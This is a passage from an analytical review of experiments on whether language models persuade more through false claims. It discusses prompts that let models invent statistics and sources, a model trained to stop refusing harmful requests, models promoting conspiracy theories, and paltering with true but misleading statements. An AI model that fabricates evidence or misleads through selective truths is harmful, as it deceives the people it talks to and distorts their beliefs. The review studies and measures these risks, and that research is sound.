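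The sample has to include claims labelled true as well as claims labelled false, because checking only the latter gives an estimate of p but not of q. In Farahat's study, checking only the advertisements labelled remote would have suggested that the labels were very accurate, because all the important mistakes were among the other advertisements. Fact-checkers also shouldn't know how far a conversation moved the participant's attitude, since this could influence their judgements. When a reader could see the salaries, his judgements about which jobs were remote followed pay about three times as steeply as when he couldn't, though the evidence for this difference was only suggestive.

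The published Levers correlations are not enough for this correction because they compare whole messages, and the formula needs error rates for individual claims. Human labels can also be wrong. Farahat compared the model's labels with the employers' own entries and found that 86% of the advertisements the model seemed to have wrongly labelled remote were remote according to their text. The two Levers fact-checkers often disagreed about accuracy, so a good sample would need several people to check each claim and a written rule for claims that are disputed, unverifiable or misleading.

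## Experiments that permit the model to fabricate

Researchers can try to induce false claims rather than count the ones a model happens to make. They randomly assign some participants to a model that may invent facts and others to the same model without that permission. They then check that the first model does make more false claims, and compare the two groups' attitudes. Three studies have included such a condition. In the earliest, from 2024, the prompt that allowed invention was the most persuasive of four. The two later studies found no clear gain in persuasiveness, but neither could have detected a modest one.

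### What the design can estimate

Random assignment avoids the main problem with counting false claims in ordinary conversations, because participants who keep asking for evidence are equally common in both groups.

Suppose a model arguing for net zero makes 10 claims per conversation, 2 of them false, and has a persuasive effect of 8.8 pp. When allowed to fabricate, it still makes 10 claims, but 6 are false and the effect is 10 pp. Dividing the extra 1.2 pp by the 4 extra false claims gives 0.30 pp per claim. Because the total stays at 10, this is the effect of replacing a true claim with a false one, not of adding a false claim.

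The division works only if the permission causes a large increase in false claims and affects attitudes solely through them. If the permission barely changes what the model says, the two groups have nearly the same conversations, so finding no difference between them is uninformative.

### Anthropic's comparison of four prompts

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic compared five of its Claude models with human writers. The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as rules for space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each. The models wrote arguments of about 250 words for the 56 claims. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again. Three people judged each argument, and 3,832 people took part in all.

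Anthropic gave each model four prompts. One asked for a case that would convince a sceptic, another for an expert's mix of rhetorical techniques, and a third for logical reasoning. The fourth, labelled "Deceptive", allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources. Anthropic found that this prompt produced the most persuasive arguments overall.

The researchers tested the differences between models for statistical significance, but they report no such test for the prompts, so the uncertainty can only be estimated roughly. If each model wrote one argument per claim under each prompt, every prompt produced 280 arguments and 840 pairs of ratings. If the changes in rating had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error for the difference between two prompts would be about 0.1 points, or 1.6 pp on a 0 to 100 scale. It would be more than twice as large for any single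 model. The study was therefore large enough to detect a moderate advantage for the deceptive prompt across all five models, but not to measure it precisely.

A more serious problem is that the deceptive prompt was also the only one that mentioned facts, statistics or sources. It may have worked because it produced more evidence, whether or not the evidence was true. The information prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues used did not mention inventing anything, and it also outperformed a bare instruction to persuade. Anthropic suggests that readers may accept information without checking it, which is plausible, but such readers should find a true statistic just as convincing.

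Anthropic also reports no fact-check of the arguments, so nobody knows how often the models fabricated claims. Other researchers could measure this, because the company has published the arguments and ratings.

### Fabricated statistics in a debate

In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) tested fabrication in an interactive setting. Each of the 33 participants completed six interactions on different topics in random order, for a total of 198 trials. In four of the six interactions, the participant debated GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, for three rounds, defending their own opinion while the model argued the other side. In the other two, the participant only read a short argument.

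For the fabricated-statistics debate, the prompt told the model to use data "including made-up ones if necessary" and to make them believable. It suggested phrasings with exact percentages, large absolute numbers and named sources. In the "mixed" debate, one copy of the model analyzed the participant's personality and background, another came up with statistics, and a third used both outputs to write the reply.

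| Condition | Average shift on a 7-point scale | Chance of a shift in the intended direction |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, no special strategy | 0.78 | 42.7% |
| Debate, fabricated statistics | 0.82 | 43.5% |
| Debate, personalised | 0.48 | 34.0% |
| Debate, mixed | 1.15 | 51.0% |
| Text written by a person | 0.83 | 32.1% |
| Text written by GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 45.9% |

On its own, permission to fabricate raised the average shift by only 0.04 points and the chance of a shift by less than one percentage point. However, every percentage in the table has a margin of error of 16 or 17 points. If the conditions are treated as independent, the effect of fabricated statistics on the average shift could be anywhere from −0.60 to 0.68 points. On a 0 to 100 scale, that is between a loss of 10 percentage points and a gain of 11, so the result is compatible with fabrication either doubling a typical persuasive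 effect or eliminating it.

The more striking comparison, 51% for the mixed debate against 32% for a text written by a person, is also uncertain. The gap of 19 percentage points corresponds to about six of the 33 participants, and its margin of error is about 24 points. Even a statistically reliable gap would be weak evidence about fabrication, because the mixed debate, unlike the human text, was interactive, personalised and written by three cooperating copies of a model. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these factors. They also had no condition in which the model had to use genuine statistics.

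A sample of this size can reveal only very large effects. With separate groups, detecting a rise from 43% to 53% in the chance of a shift would take about 390 people per condition. The transcripts do suggest why invented statistics may not help much. Even a very large figure can address a concern that the listener doesn't have. In a debate about making companies disclose their climate impact, for example, the model invented figures on what reporting would cost companies, although its opponent favoured regulation.

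### Telling Llama to make things up

Hackenburg and colleagues tested fabrication on a much larger scale. In their second experiment, 961 people talked to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, under the usual information prompt. Another 1,840 talked to it under a deception prompt, which cast the model as an "unscrupulous canvasser" and told it to make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth.

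The deception prompt lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.51 percentage points (95% interval 0.72 to 4.29). Persuasion also fell by 0.73 percentage points, but the interval (−1.74 to 0.28) includes zero.

This is only weak evidence for the researchers' view that false claims are a byproduct, because the instruction to fabricate barely changed accuracy. In an average conversation, 73% of claims were accurate under the deception prompt, compared with about 75% under the information prompt. At nine claims per conversation, roughly the average for the information prompt in that experiment, the deception prompt added less than one false claim every four conversations.

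Suppose a false claim is twice as persuasive as a true one, adding 0.60 pp instead of 0.30 pp. Replacing 0.25 true claims with false ones would then raise persuasion by about 0.07 pp. The standard error of the comparison, a measure of how far chance alone tends to shift the result, was 0.51 pp. An experiment would need about 1.6 million participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

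It isn't clear why Llama invented so little. It may have had enough true evidence to work with, or the fact-checking model may have missed some of its inventions. Llama may also have refused to fabricate. In pilot tests, Timm and colleagues found that most models refused when a prompt used words such as "deception", but cooperated when the prompt merely allowed made-up statistics. However, Hackenburg and colleagues had removed refusals from the data they used to train their open models for chat, which makes refusal a less likely explanation.

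The comparison group also seems to have contained more than the 961 people assigned to it. The statistics reported for the persuasion result imply a sample of about 3,609, which is 808 more than the two groups combined. Close to 808 people talked to the same model under the information prompt elsewhere in the experiment, and the reward model chose the replies for about half of them. Since the reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 pp on average, including these conversations would have raised the comparison group's average by about 0.5 pp, which could account for most of the apparent loss from fabrication.

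### How much persuasion the result leaves room for

The upper end of the interval can be used to work out how persuasive false claims might still be. If persuasion rises in proportion to the share of claims that are false, the most that the Llama result allows is:

0.28 pp ÷ 2.51 points = 0.11 pp of persuasion per point of inaccuracy

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o became 16 points less accurate under the information prompt. Multiplying by 16 gives about 1.8 pp, half of the 3.6 pp that the prompt added to that model's persuasive effect. So the Llama experiment, taken at face value, can't rule out that inaccuracy accounts for half the gain.

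The same calculation gives a loss of 11 percentage points at the lower end of the interval. Hardly anyone would believe that inaccuracy made GPT-4o that much less persuasive. The range is so wide because the calculation multiplies a noisy result by more than six.

The figure of 1.8 pp depends on several assumptions, and changing either of two of them raises it considerably.

| Assumption | Most that a 16-point fall in accuracy could add |
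|---|---|
| Persuasion depends on the share of false claims | 1.8 pp |
| As above, after removing the estimated influence of the reward model | 4.3 pp |
| Persuasion depends on the number of false claims | 5.5 pp |

The last row matters because GPT-4o made far more claims than Llama. In a conversation with 28 claims, a 16-point fall in accuracy adds about 4.4 false claims. The Llama result allows an effect of up to 1.24 pp per false claim, since its 0.28 pp comes from less than a quarter of a false claim. On that row's assumption, the added false claims could account for more than the whole gain from the information prompt, so the experiment places no useful limit on their role.

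By contrast, allowing for uncertainty about the 2.51 points raises the upper limit only slightly, from 1.8 pp to about 1.9 pp, if the errors in the two results are unrelated.

The calculation also assumes that a false claim from Llama adds as much persuasion as one from GPT-4o, even though the two arise differently. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish strategic deception, which depends on a model's instructions or rewards, from hallucination. Llama's instructions were to invent something only where it would persuade better than the truth. GPT-4o had no such instructions, and many of its false claims may have been ordinary mistakes with no persuasive advantage. In that case, the limit for GPT-4o should be lower. It should also be lower if the fact-checking model missed more of Llama's deliberate inventions than of GPT-4o's mistakes,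 because Llama would then have made more false claims than the 2.51 points suggest.

### Permission to invent changes more than accuracy

A model arguing for heat pumps might truthfully write that many households save money. If it is allowed to fabricate, it can write that a study of 4,200 homes found an average saving of £912 a year. The second message is less accurate, but more specific, sounds more confident and cites a source. Any of these three features could affect the reader, and a true statement that shared them might work equally well.

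The prompts encourage such changes. Timm and colleagues gave their model sample phrases with decimal points and named sources, and the deception prompt for Llama told it to present fabrications "clearly and authoritatively". A model that is allowed to fabricate may also make more claims, since it is no longer limited to facts it can recall. Hackenburg and colleagues compare their two prompts on accuracy and persuasion, but not on the number of claims.

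These side effects can also hide a benefit of fabrication. The published deception prompt omits much of the information prompt's advice, such as answering common misconceptions with facts. If that advice helps persuade people, losing it could have cancelled out a gain from the invented claims. The −0.73 pp is therefore the effect of switching prompts, not of fabrication alone.

These experiments can still be useful. Someone worried about propaganda may want to measure everything propagandists gain from being free to invent material, including impressive figures and convenient sources. But the experiments don't show whether the same message would have been less persuasive if its claims had been true.

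### A 2026 study of misaligned models

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small Llama model on web pages promoting conspiracy theories. They then trained a copy further on persuasive arguments, and a third version on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments. In the experiment, 835 Americans read either neutral texts or texts on ten political issues written by one of these models or by GPT-4.

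The average attitude change was 0.103 on the study's scale for the conspiracy-trained model, 0.055 for GPT-4 and 0.056 for the neutral texts. The difference between the conspiracy-trained model and GPT-4 may be due to chance, as the reported averages and standard deviations give it a 95% interval of roughly −0.001 to 0.097. The models also differ in size and in nearly all of their training. The researchers didn't measure the accuracy of the texts, so the study provides no evidence that the conspiracy-trained model made more false claims about the US penny or online learning, though a model trained on conspiracy websites may well do so.

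Further training on persuasive arguments produced a clearer increase, to 0.178. Those arguments came from the dataset Anthropic published in 2024, which presumably includes the ones written with permission to fabricate. The model could have learned to invent evidence, to argue better, or both, so Dalmiere and colleagues add no direct evidence on whether false claims persuade, though fact-checking their texts might provide some.

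### What a stronger experiment would need

A better experiment would require the model to fabricate claims instead of merely permitting it. Two groups could each talk to a different version of the same model. Both versions would make ten claims per conversation, each with a specific figure and a named source, in replies of similar length and tone. One version would use evidence that researchers had already verified. The other would have to invent most of its claims, with figures about as striking as the true ones. Fact-checkers who didn't know which version they were reading would then confirm that the two differed in accuracy, and the researchers would check that the number of claims and the style matched.

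If this raised the share of false claims from 5% to 65%, or by six claims per conversation, and each false claim added 0.30 pp more than a true one, the groups would differ by 1.8 pp. Judging by how much attitudes varied in the Llama comparison, about 1,100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Hackenburg and colleagues had more people than that, so the main weakness of their test was the tiny increase in false claims, not the sample size.

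With the same number of participants, a result of zero would also be informative, because the margin of error would be about 1 percentage point. That would limit the difference in persuasive effect between a false claim and a true one to about 0.17 percentage points in either direction. A third group could talk to a model with no limit on how striking its fabrications were. Comparing this group with the one whose model fabricates within limits would show how much of the benefit of fabricating comes from being able to choose a more impressive number.

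Letting a model fabricate claims means deliberately misleading participants, which limits what an experiment can measure. Timm and colleagues told their participants about the invented statistics as soon as the study ended, so they could not test whether the changes in opinion lasted. They had also warned everyone at the start that language models sometimes make things up, which may have made people more sceptical of both true and false claims.

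## Experiments that confine the model to true claims

If false claims account for much of a model's persuasiveness, telling it to argue truthfully should make it less persuasive. One study compared a model with and without this instruction in conversations about conspiracy theories. The instruction cut the model's ability to promote a conspiracy theory by about 60%, but had little effect on its ability to argue against one. This is the strongest evidence so far that false claims contribute to a model's persuasiveness. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign the instruction, which also led the model to change sides in some conversations.

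### Arguing for and against a conspiracy

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The software then randomly assigned each of them to a model that argued for or against the theory. They sent four or five messages on average and then rated their belief again. The paper is an expanded version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, with slightly different figures.

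The experiments had no control group, so the results are changes in belief from before to after the conversation, not persuasive effects in the sense used so far. Costello and colleagues justify the lack of a control group by citing similar earlier experiments, in which people who talked to a chatbot about something else hardly changed their belief.

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The first used a version that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained to stop refusing harmful requests, and the second used OpenAI's standard version. In both, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. The third used the standard version again, but the prompt replaced this permission with an instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". A separate model with web search scored the claims from 0 to 100, and claims scoring below 40 count as false in this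 study.

| Version of GPT-4o | Argued | Average accuracy | False claims | Belief change in the intended direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed (1,092 people) | for | 65.0 | 26.5% | 13.6 points |
| Safeguards removed | against | 77.2 | 11.8% | 12.1 points |
| Standard (814 people) | for | 67.5 | 22.8% | 11.9 points |
| Standard | against | 87.0 | 4.5% | 12.9 points |
| Truth constraint (818 people) | for | 85.6 | 5.9% | 4.6 points |
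| Truth constraint | against | 89.9 | 4.0% | 11.0 points |

Without the truth constraint, the model was on average about as persuasive when it argued for the conspiracy as when it argued against it, although it made far more false claims when it argued for it. In the first experiment, however, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

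The first two experiments provide little evidence that a less accurate model is more persuasive. When arguing against conspiracies, the model without safeguards made false claims more than twice as often as the standard model, yet it changed belief by 0.7 points less (95% interval from 3.7 points less to 2.2 points more). When arguing for conspiracies, it was only slightly less accurate than the standard model and 1.7 points more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

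When the model was confined to true claims, its arguments against conspiracy theories remained nearly as persuasive, but the effect of its arguments for them fell from 11.9 points to 4.5. A fact-check of the theories rated 91% false and 2% true. The simplest explanation is that a model needs false claims to argue well for a false conclusion.

### What else differed in the third experiment

Participants weren't randomly assigned to the constrained or unconstrained model. Each experiment recruited its own participants, so the two groups could differ. Those given the constrained model were, for example, about 11 years younger on average (48 against 59). Age probably doesn't explain the result, because it had no reliable association with how much the models changed people's beliefs. If this group had been harder to persuade in general, it would also have resisted the arguments against conspiracies,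 but it mostly didn't. The researchers chose the new prompt before collecting the data, but they didn't preregister the third experiment and describe all its results as exploratory.

The revised prompt withdrew the permission to invent evidence, added a demand for accuracy, and told the model to aim for "factual veracity/logical accuracy" as well as persuasion. A model that follows this last instruction should avoid misleading inferences as well as false statements. Some of the loss in persuasiveness may therefore come from better reasoning, which would have weakened the case for most conspiracy theories even if every claim in it had already been true.

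A shortage of material doesn't seem to be the explanation. The standard model made an average of 12.6 checkable claims about the theory per conversation and the constrained model made 12.0, and both wrote about 1,250 words. These averages combine conversations for and against the conspiracy theory, so any drop in the pro-conspiracy conversations could be somewhat larger. They also don't measure how forcefully the model argued, and twelve carefully qualified claims make a weaker case than twelve that all point the same way.

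The claim counts can be used to estimate how persuasive false claims would have to be to explain the loss in belief change. Without the constraint, conversations averaged 12.6 claims, of which 22.8%, or about 2.9, were false. With it, they averaged 12.0 claims, of which 5.9%, or about 0.7, were false. The constraint therefore removed roughly 2.2 false claims per conversation and added about 1.6 others. If every claim, false or not, were worth 0.30 points, the slope in the Levers study, belief change would have fallen by less than 0.2 points. To produce the whole loss of 7.4 points, each false claim would have to be worth more than 3 points.

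This is possible, since someone who is unsure whether the moon landings were faked might find one invented confession by an engineer more persuasive than ten suggestive facts. But we would also expect a loss this large if the constraint changed something besides the false claims, and in some conversations it clearly did.

### When the model changes sides

When prompted to argue for the conspiracy theory, the constrained model did so in 85.2% of conversations, compared with 97% for the standard model. In many of the remaining conversations, it began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, which lowers the average for the whole group.

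A short calculation gives an idea of how much. If x is the average change in the conversations where the model did as instructed, then:

0.852 × x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

This gives an x of about 7.8 points. Changing sides would then account for about 3.3 of the 7.4 points lost, or slightly less than half, and weaker advocacy for the other 4.1. Costello and colleagues instead attribute the reduction largely to the model changing sides. But their own comparison gives a result similar to this estimate. In conversations where the model complied, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect.

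The 64% is hard to interpret because the model's compliance was not random. It presumably changed sides most often on theories for which it could find little true support. Excluding those conversations from the third experiment, but not the matching ones from the second, means comparing more defensible theories with a full set. People might be easier to persuade of a defensible theory, in which case the 64% understates how much the constraint weakened the model's arguments. But it overstates the weakening if people were harder to persuade of these theories because they had already heard the best evidence.

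Costello and colleagues addressed part of this problem by also testing how the model would have responded to each participant under the opposite instruction. They then compared people who heard a case for a conspiracy with people who heard a case against one, including only participants for whom the model would have followed either instruction. The comparison works because they judged compliance from the model's first substantive reply, which depends mostly on what the participant wrote before random assignment. Among these 740 people, the case for the conspiracy was 3.1 points weaker than the case against it (interval 0.1 to 6.1 points).

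The standard model had also been slightly weaker when arguing for conspiracies, by 1.0 points. The truth constraint added about 2.1 points to this disadvantage, with an interval from −1.9 to 6.1 if the two experiments are treated as independent. The same calculation gives 5.5 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 9.5, when it includes participants with whom the model changed sides. So the constraint clearly made the model worse at promoting conspiracies relative to debunking them. But the evidence that honest advocacy is weaker than dishonest advocacy is much less certain when the model's refusals to argue the case are excluded.

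A cleaner comparison would give the model the constrained prompt and the opening messages from the second experiment, then keep only the participants for whom it would have argued as instructed. Those participants had talked to an unconstrained model about theories that the constrained model would also defend.

### Newer models with permission to invent

A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, shows how much the results depend on whether a model agrees to argue its assigned side. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the prompt told the model to promote the conspiracy.

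| Model | Complied | False claims | Change in belief in the conspiracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 made few false claims and didn't promote the conspiracy theory, mainly because it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Its result is therefore almost no evidence of how persuasive a model would be if it argued for the theory using only true claims.

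Among the three models that usually complied, those that made false claims more often increased belief less, the opposite of what one would expect if false claims drove persuasion. Claude made false claims about half as often as Gemini and increased belief by 7 points more. Gemini's lower compliance probably explains part of this gap, and the models differ in many other ways. Still, persuasion did not visibly increase as the rate of false claims rose from 41% to over 80%. This fits a pattern of diminishing returns, in which some invented evidence helps to support a false conclusion but more adds little.

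### Misleading people with true statements

Even with the truth constraint, the model increased belief in conspiracies by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues think it did this by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For instance, a model could write to someone worried about chemtrails that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and that the US Army secretly sprayed chemicals over American cities during the Cold War. Both statements are true, but together they suggest that the white lines behind airliners might be something similar, especially if the model leaves out the fact that aircraft exhaust forms ice crystals in cold air.

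The researchers distinguish the truth of each claim, which is all that fact-checking measures, from the truth of the conclusion the claims support. A model can also mislead people by how it presents facts. *JANUS* (2026), which tests how models distort messages built from facts, draws on earlier psychological research in which the order of arguments and the precision of numbers changed how people interpreted them.

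For evidence of paltering, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims. Belief rose by 10.7 points in these conversations in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. In the second experiment, the model was free to lie, but these conversations raised belief by almost the same amount as pro-conspiracy conversations did on average.

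However, nobody randomly assigned people to accurate conversations. Some theories have more true material to draw on, so a person who describes one will tend to get both a more accurate conversation and a better argument. False claims could therefore have a real advantage on theories with little true support, even though the averages are similar.

Across the experiments, the most accurate conversations with the standard model moved belief by about 6 points more than the most accurate ones with the constrained model. Each group had fewer than 100 people, and judging by how much answers varied in the full samples, the margin of error is about 5 points. If the gap is real, the constraint must have changed something besides the accuracy of individual claims. The constrained model may add context that keeps true statements from misleading people, whereas the standard model still builds the most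 compelling case it can, even when its statements are true.

The remaining 4.6 points could have other sources. The constrained model still made about 0.7 false claims per conversation, and the fact-checking model may have missed more. Some people may have become more confident because a chatbot took seriously a theory they already half believed. The study didn't have anyone label conversations for paltering, so paltering remains a plausible but unmeasured explanation.

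Models that are free to lie don't seem to prefer paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) checked whether persuaders trying to get people to choose a wrong answer would avoid outright falsehoods and rely on misleading truths instead. It found false statements in 51% of the language models' conversations and misleading ones in 37%, though it cautions that misleading statements are harder to recognise. Models may resort to paltering when they can't lie, and if so, experiments with unconstrained models will underestimate how well it works.

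### Why the cost depends on the conclusion

The truth constraint had very different effects on arguments for and against conspiracies. The effect of arguing against them fell by 1.9 points, from 12.9 to 11.0, which could be chance. Costello and colleagues describe the effects of debunking as equivalent across the experiments, but the reported intervals are consistent with anything from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 5.

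The constraint also had few false claims to remove when the model argued against conspiracies. The standard model's claims were already 87% accurate on average, and the share of false claims fell only from 4.5% to 4.0%. The result suggests that a model with a well-supported conclusion doesn't need to lie, but it doesn't test what happens when a model has been making many false claims for such a conclusion. The closest test is the comparison with the model without safeguards, which persuaded no better and whose claims against conspiracies were 11.8% false.

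Few true claims support a conspiracy theory, so false claims give a persuader more to cite. Limiting a model to true claims would therefore weaken its case for a conspiracy even if true and false claims were equally persuasive one by one. The conspiracy experiments are thus compatible with individual false claims being no more persuasive than true ones.

### Ordinary policy issues

Most political stances aren't true or false in the way a conspiracy theory is. People can disagree about net zero while accepting the same figures, and both sides usually have some good evidence. A truth constraint should therefore reduce persuasion less than it did for conspiracies, but no published experiment on ordinary policy issues appears to have compared a truth-constrained model with an unconstrained one.

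*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 to be truthful and not to fabricate evidence while it argued against misconceptions about economic policy. Among people who received no warning about the model, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, equivalent to 30 points out of 100. A model with this instruction can therefore be persuasive. But the model had the same instruction in every group, so the study can't show whether it would have been more persuasive without it. The model was also defending the consensus of economists, where a truth constraint should reduce persuasiveness least.

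In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) varied whether a chatbot used facts. Their standard prompts for elections in the United States, Canada and Poland asked for a "fact-based" approach, but some participants in Canada and Poland talked to a chatbot told to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, the share of people intending to vote for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after a standard conversation in his favour, but by only 2.5 points after one without facts. The difference didn't appear reliably for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for vote choice in Poland. This comparison removes true and false claims together, so it shows that factual material can matter but doesn't separate the effect of true claims from that of false ones. In another of the team's experiments, on legalising psychedelics, the only chatbot explicitly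 told not to say anything false was the control group's, which argued that cats are better than dogs.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested political persuasion on the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. It included an information prompt but did not confine the models to true claims.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* provides the best evidence that a model can persuade people on policy while making few false claims. Its 1,500 British participants talked to GPT-5.6 Terra, which was given the information prompt from the Levers study, and 95.7% of the model's claims scored above 50. Support for the assigned policy rose by 12.6 points in the group that received no disclosure.

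False claims can't explain much of the 12.6 points. The model made an average of only 0.36 false claims per conversation. Even at 0.60 points per claim, twice the Levers slope, they would contribute about 0.2 points. The procedure found no false claims in three quarters of the conversations that contained checkable claims.

The same prompt had made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o only 62% accurate, with a persuasive effect of 15.4 pp. The difference between 15.4 and 12.6 pp doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the studies also differed in other ways. The 2026 figure is the change in participants' views from before the chat to after it, with no control group that talked about something else. The researchers also picked 60 issues on which the Levers study had found large effects, between about 10 and 21 points, and let participants stop after two rounds of chat. Some of these differences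 raise the 2026 figure and others lower it. GPT-5.6 Terra was also accurate without being told to be, so the study couldn't test how a truth constraint would affect a less accurate model.

High accuracy also does not rule out paltering, since a model can present true evidence for one side and leave out everything inconvenient. Another result from the same study suggests that how much true claims persuade depends on what readers know about their source. One group was told beforehand that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and hide this goal. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points, although 95.2% of the claims they received were accurate, nearly the same share as in the group that was not told.

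To measure how much requiring true claims reduces a model's persuasiveness on policy issues, researchers could randomly assign both this constraint and the side the model defends, and include some issues on which one side has much better evidence. Judging by the variation in the Levers study, about 2,200 people in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.8 percentage points between the two sides in how much the constraint reduces persuasion.

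The researchers would also need a way to keep the model supplied with true material. An instruction leaves this to the model, but a program can check each draft and replace unsupported claims. *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (2024) describes one such system, PersuaBot, which replaces unsupported claims with new ones based on retrieved facts. It was more accurate and more persuasive than an earlier method that only removed unsupported claims. With that method, the chatbot kept arguing after its claims were removed and made up more. Accuracy also tended to fall when users were hard to convince, so a policy experiment would have to check that the constraint holds for both sceptical and agreeable participants.

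Finally, the model has to keep arguing for its side. Even GPT-5.6 Terra declined in 5 of 10 test runs to advocate a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals", and the researchers had to soften the wording before it complied reliably.

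## Removing or correcting false claims in finished messages

The most direct way to test whether false claims persuade is to take messages a model has already written, remove the false claims from some copies, and randomly assign people to read the original or edited version. No published experiment appears to have done this with human readers. In the closest studies, researchers removed all factual evidence, shortened the messages, or corrected false claims after people had read them. These studies show that much of the persuasive effect comes from evidence, but not how much of that is due to false evidence.

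### Messages that happen to contain no false claims

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, about three quarters of the conversations that contained checkable claims had no false ones, so some people in effect read verified-only messages. An analyst could compare these conversations with the rest, but the study did not randomly assign people to accurate conversations, and a conversation with more claims is more likely to include a false one. If each claim independently had the study's average 4.3% chance of being false, 84% of conversations with 4 claims would contain no false ones, compared with 42% of those with 20. The fully accurate conversations would therefore tend to contain less evidence of any kind.

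In their 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If false claims added nothing, the number of accurate claims should predict persuasion at least as well as the total. The results therefore suggest, indirectly, that deleting false claims would make messages less persuasive. However, the conditions also differed in other ways, and mistakes by the fact-checking model would make the count of accurate claims a weaker predictor of persuasion.

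The PersuaBot study comes closer to an editing experiment, since it compared deleting unsupported claims with replacing them. But both methods edited messages during a live conversation, so each edit could change everything that followed.

### Removing all the evidence

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, 1,290 Americans described a theory they believed and rated their confidence in it, which averaged 81.8 out of 100. When GPT-4 argued against the theory with reasons and evidence, in the baseline version, belief fell by 10.9 points. The researchers randomly assigned 129 people to a "No Facts" version, in which the model still said the theory was false but had to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning. Belief fell by only 3.8 points. After adjusting for people's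 starting beliefs, the effect was 7.17 points smaller than in the baseline version. The researchers' statistical model gives a 95% probability that the true difference is between 2.83 and 11.39 points.

Lin and colleagues found a similar loss in their election experiments. Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100 and talked to a chatbot that promoted one of them. In Canada, people who talked to the chatbot for Pierre Poilievre ended up 10.0 points further towards him than people who talked to the one for Mark Carney. When the prompt banned facts, the gap was 4.2 points. In Poland, the same change reduced the gap from 9.9 points to 2.2. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots promoting opposing candidates, so it is about twice as large as the effect of one.

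Banning facts removes true and false claims together, so these results show that evidence matters but not whether false evidence does. The loss in persuasiveness could be equally large if only true claims persuaded, if only false ones did, or if both did.

False claims probably account for little of the 7.17 points. In the conspiracy experiments with GPT-4o, 4.5% of the standard model's claims were false when it argued against a theory. If GPT-4 had a similar error rate in the *Just the Facts* baseline, about 1.2 of its 26.2 claims per conversation were false. If every claim was equally persuasive and the loss came entirely from missing claims, the false claims would account for about 0.3 points.

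The bans also changed more than the number of claims. The No Facts model made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its first messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events under discussion, such as the victims of 9/11. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt removed facts, sources and precision at once. Lin and colleagues also banned reasoning and critical thinking in their prompt, and asked for "compelling analogies and metaphors" instead.

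In Canada, messages also became less accurate when the prompt banned facts, with the average score falling from about 80.7 to 75.9. Accuracy and persuasion therefore fell together, but this isn't necessarily evidence against the idea that false claims persuade, because Lin and colleagues' fact-checking model marked passages down for opinion as well as error. For example, it described a passage praising Kamala Harris's transparency as subjective and heavily biased, and gave it 0 out of 100. Messages without facts have room for more praise of this kind, so they may have scored lower without containing more false claims. In Poland, banning facts had no reliable effect on accuracy.

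### When one side is less accurate

In each of the three countries in the same study, the chatbots for one candidate were less accurate than those for the other, which allows another comparison. The figures below, from Lin and colleagues, cover the standard prompts, which allowed facts. The effect is the change from before to after the conversation, measured in the United States as the percentage of people intending to vote for the promoted candidate, and in Canada and Poland as preference on the 0 to 100 scale.

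| Country | Less accurate chatbot | Accuracy gap | Effect of the less accurate chatbot | Effect of the other chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | for Donald Trump | 22.5 points | 1.41 | 2.13 |
| Canada | for Pierre Poilievre | 2.2 points | 5.15 | 4.55 |
| Poland | for Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points | 5.17 | 5.24 |

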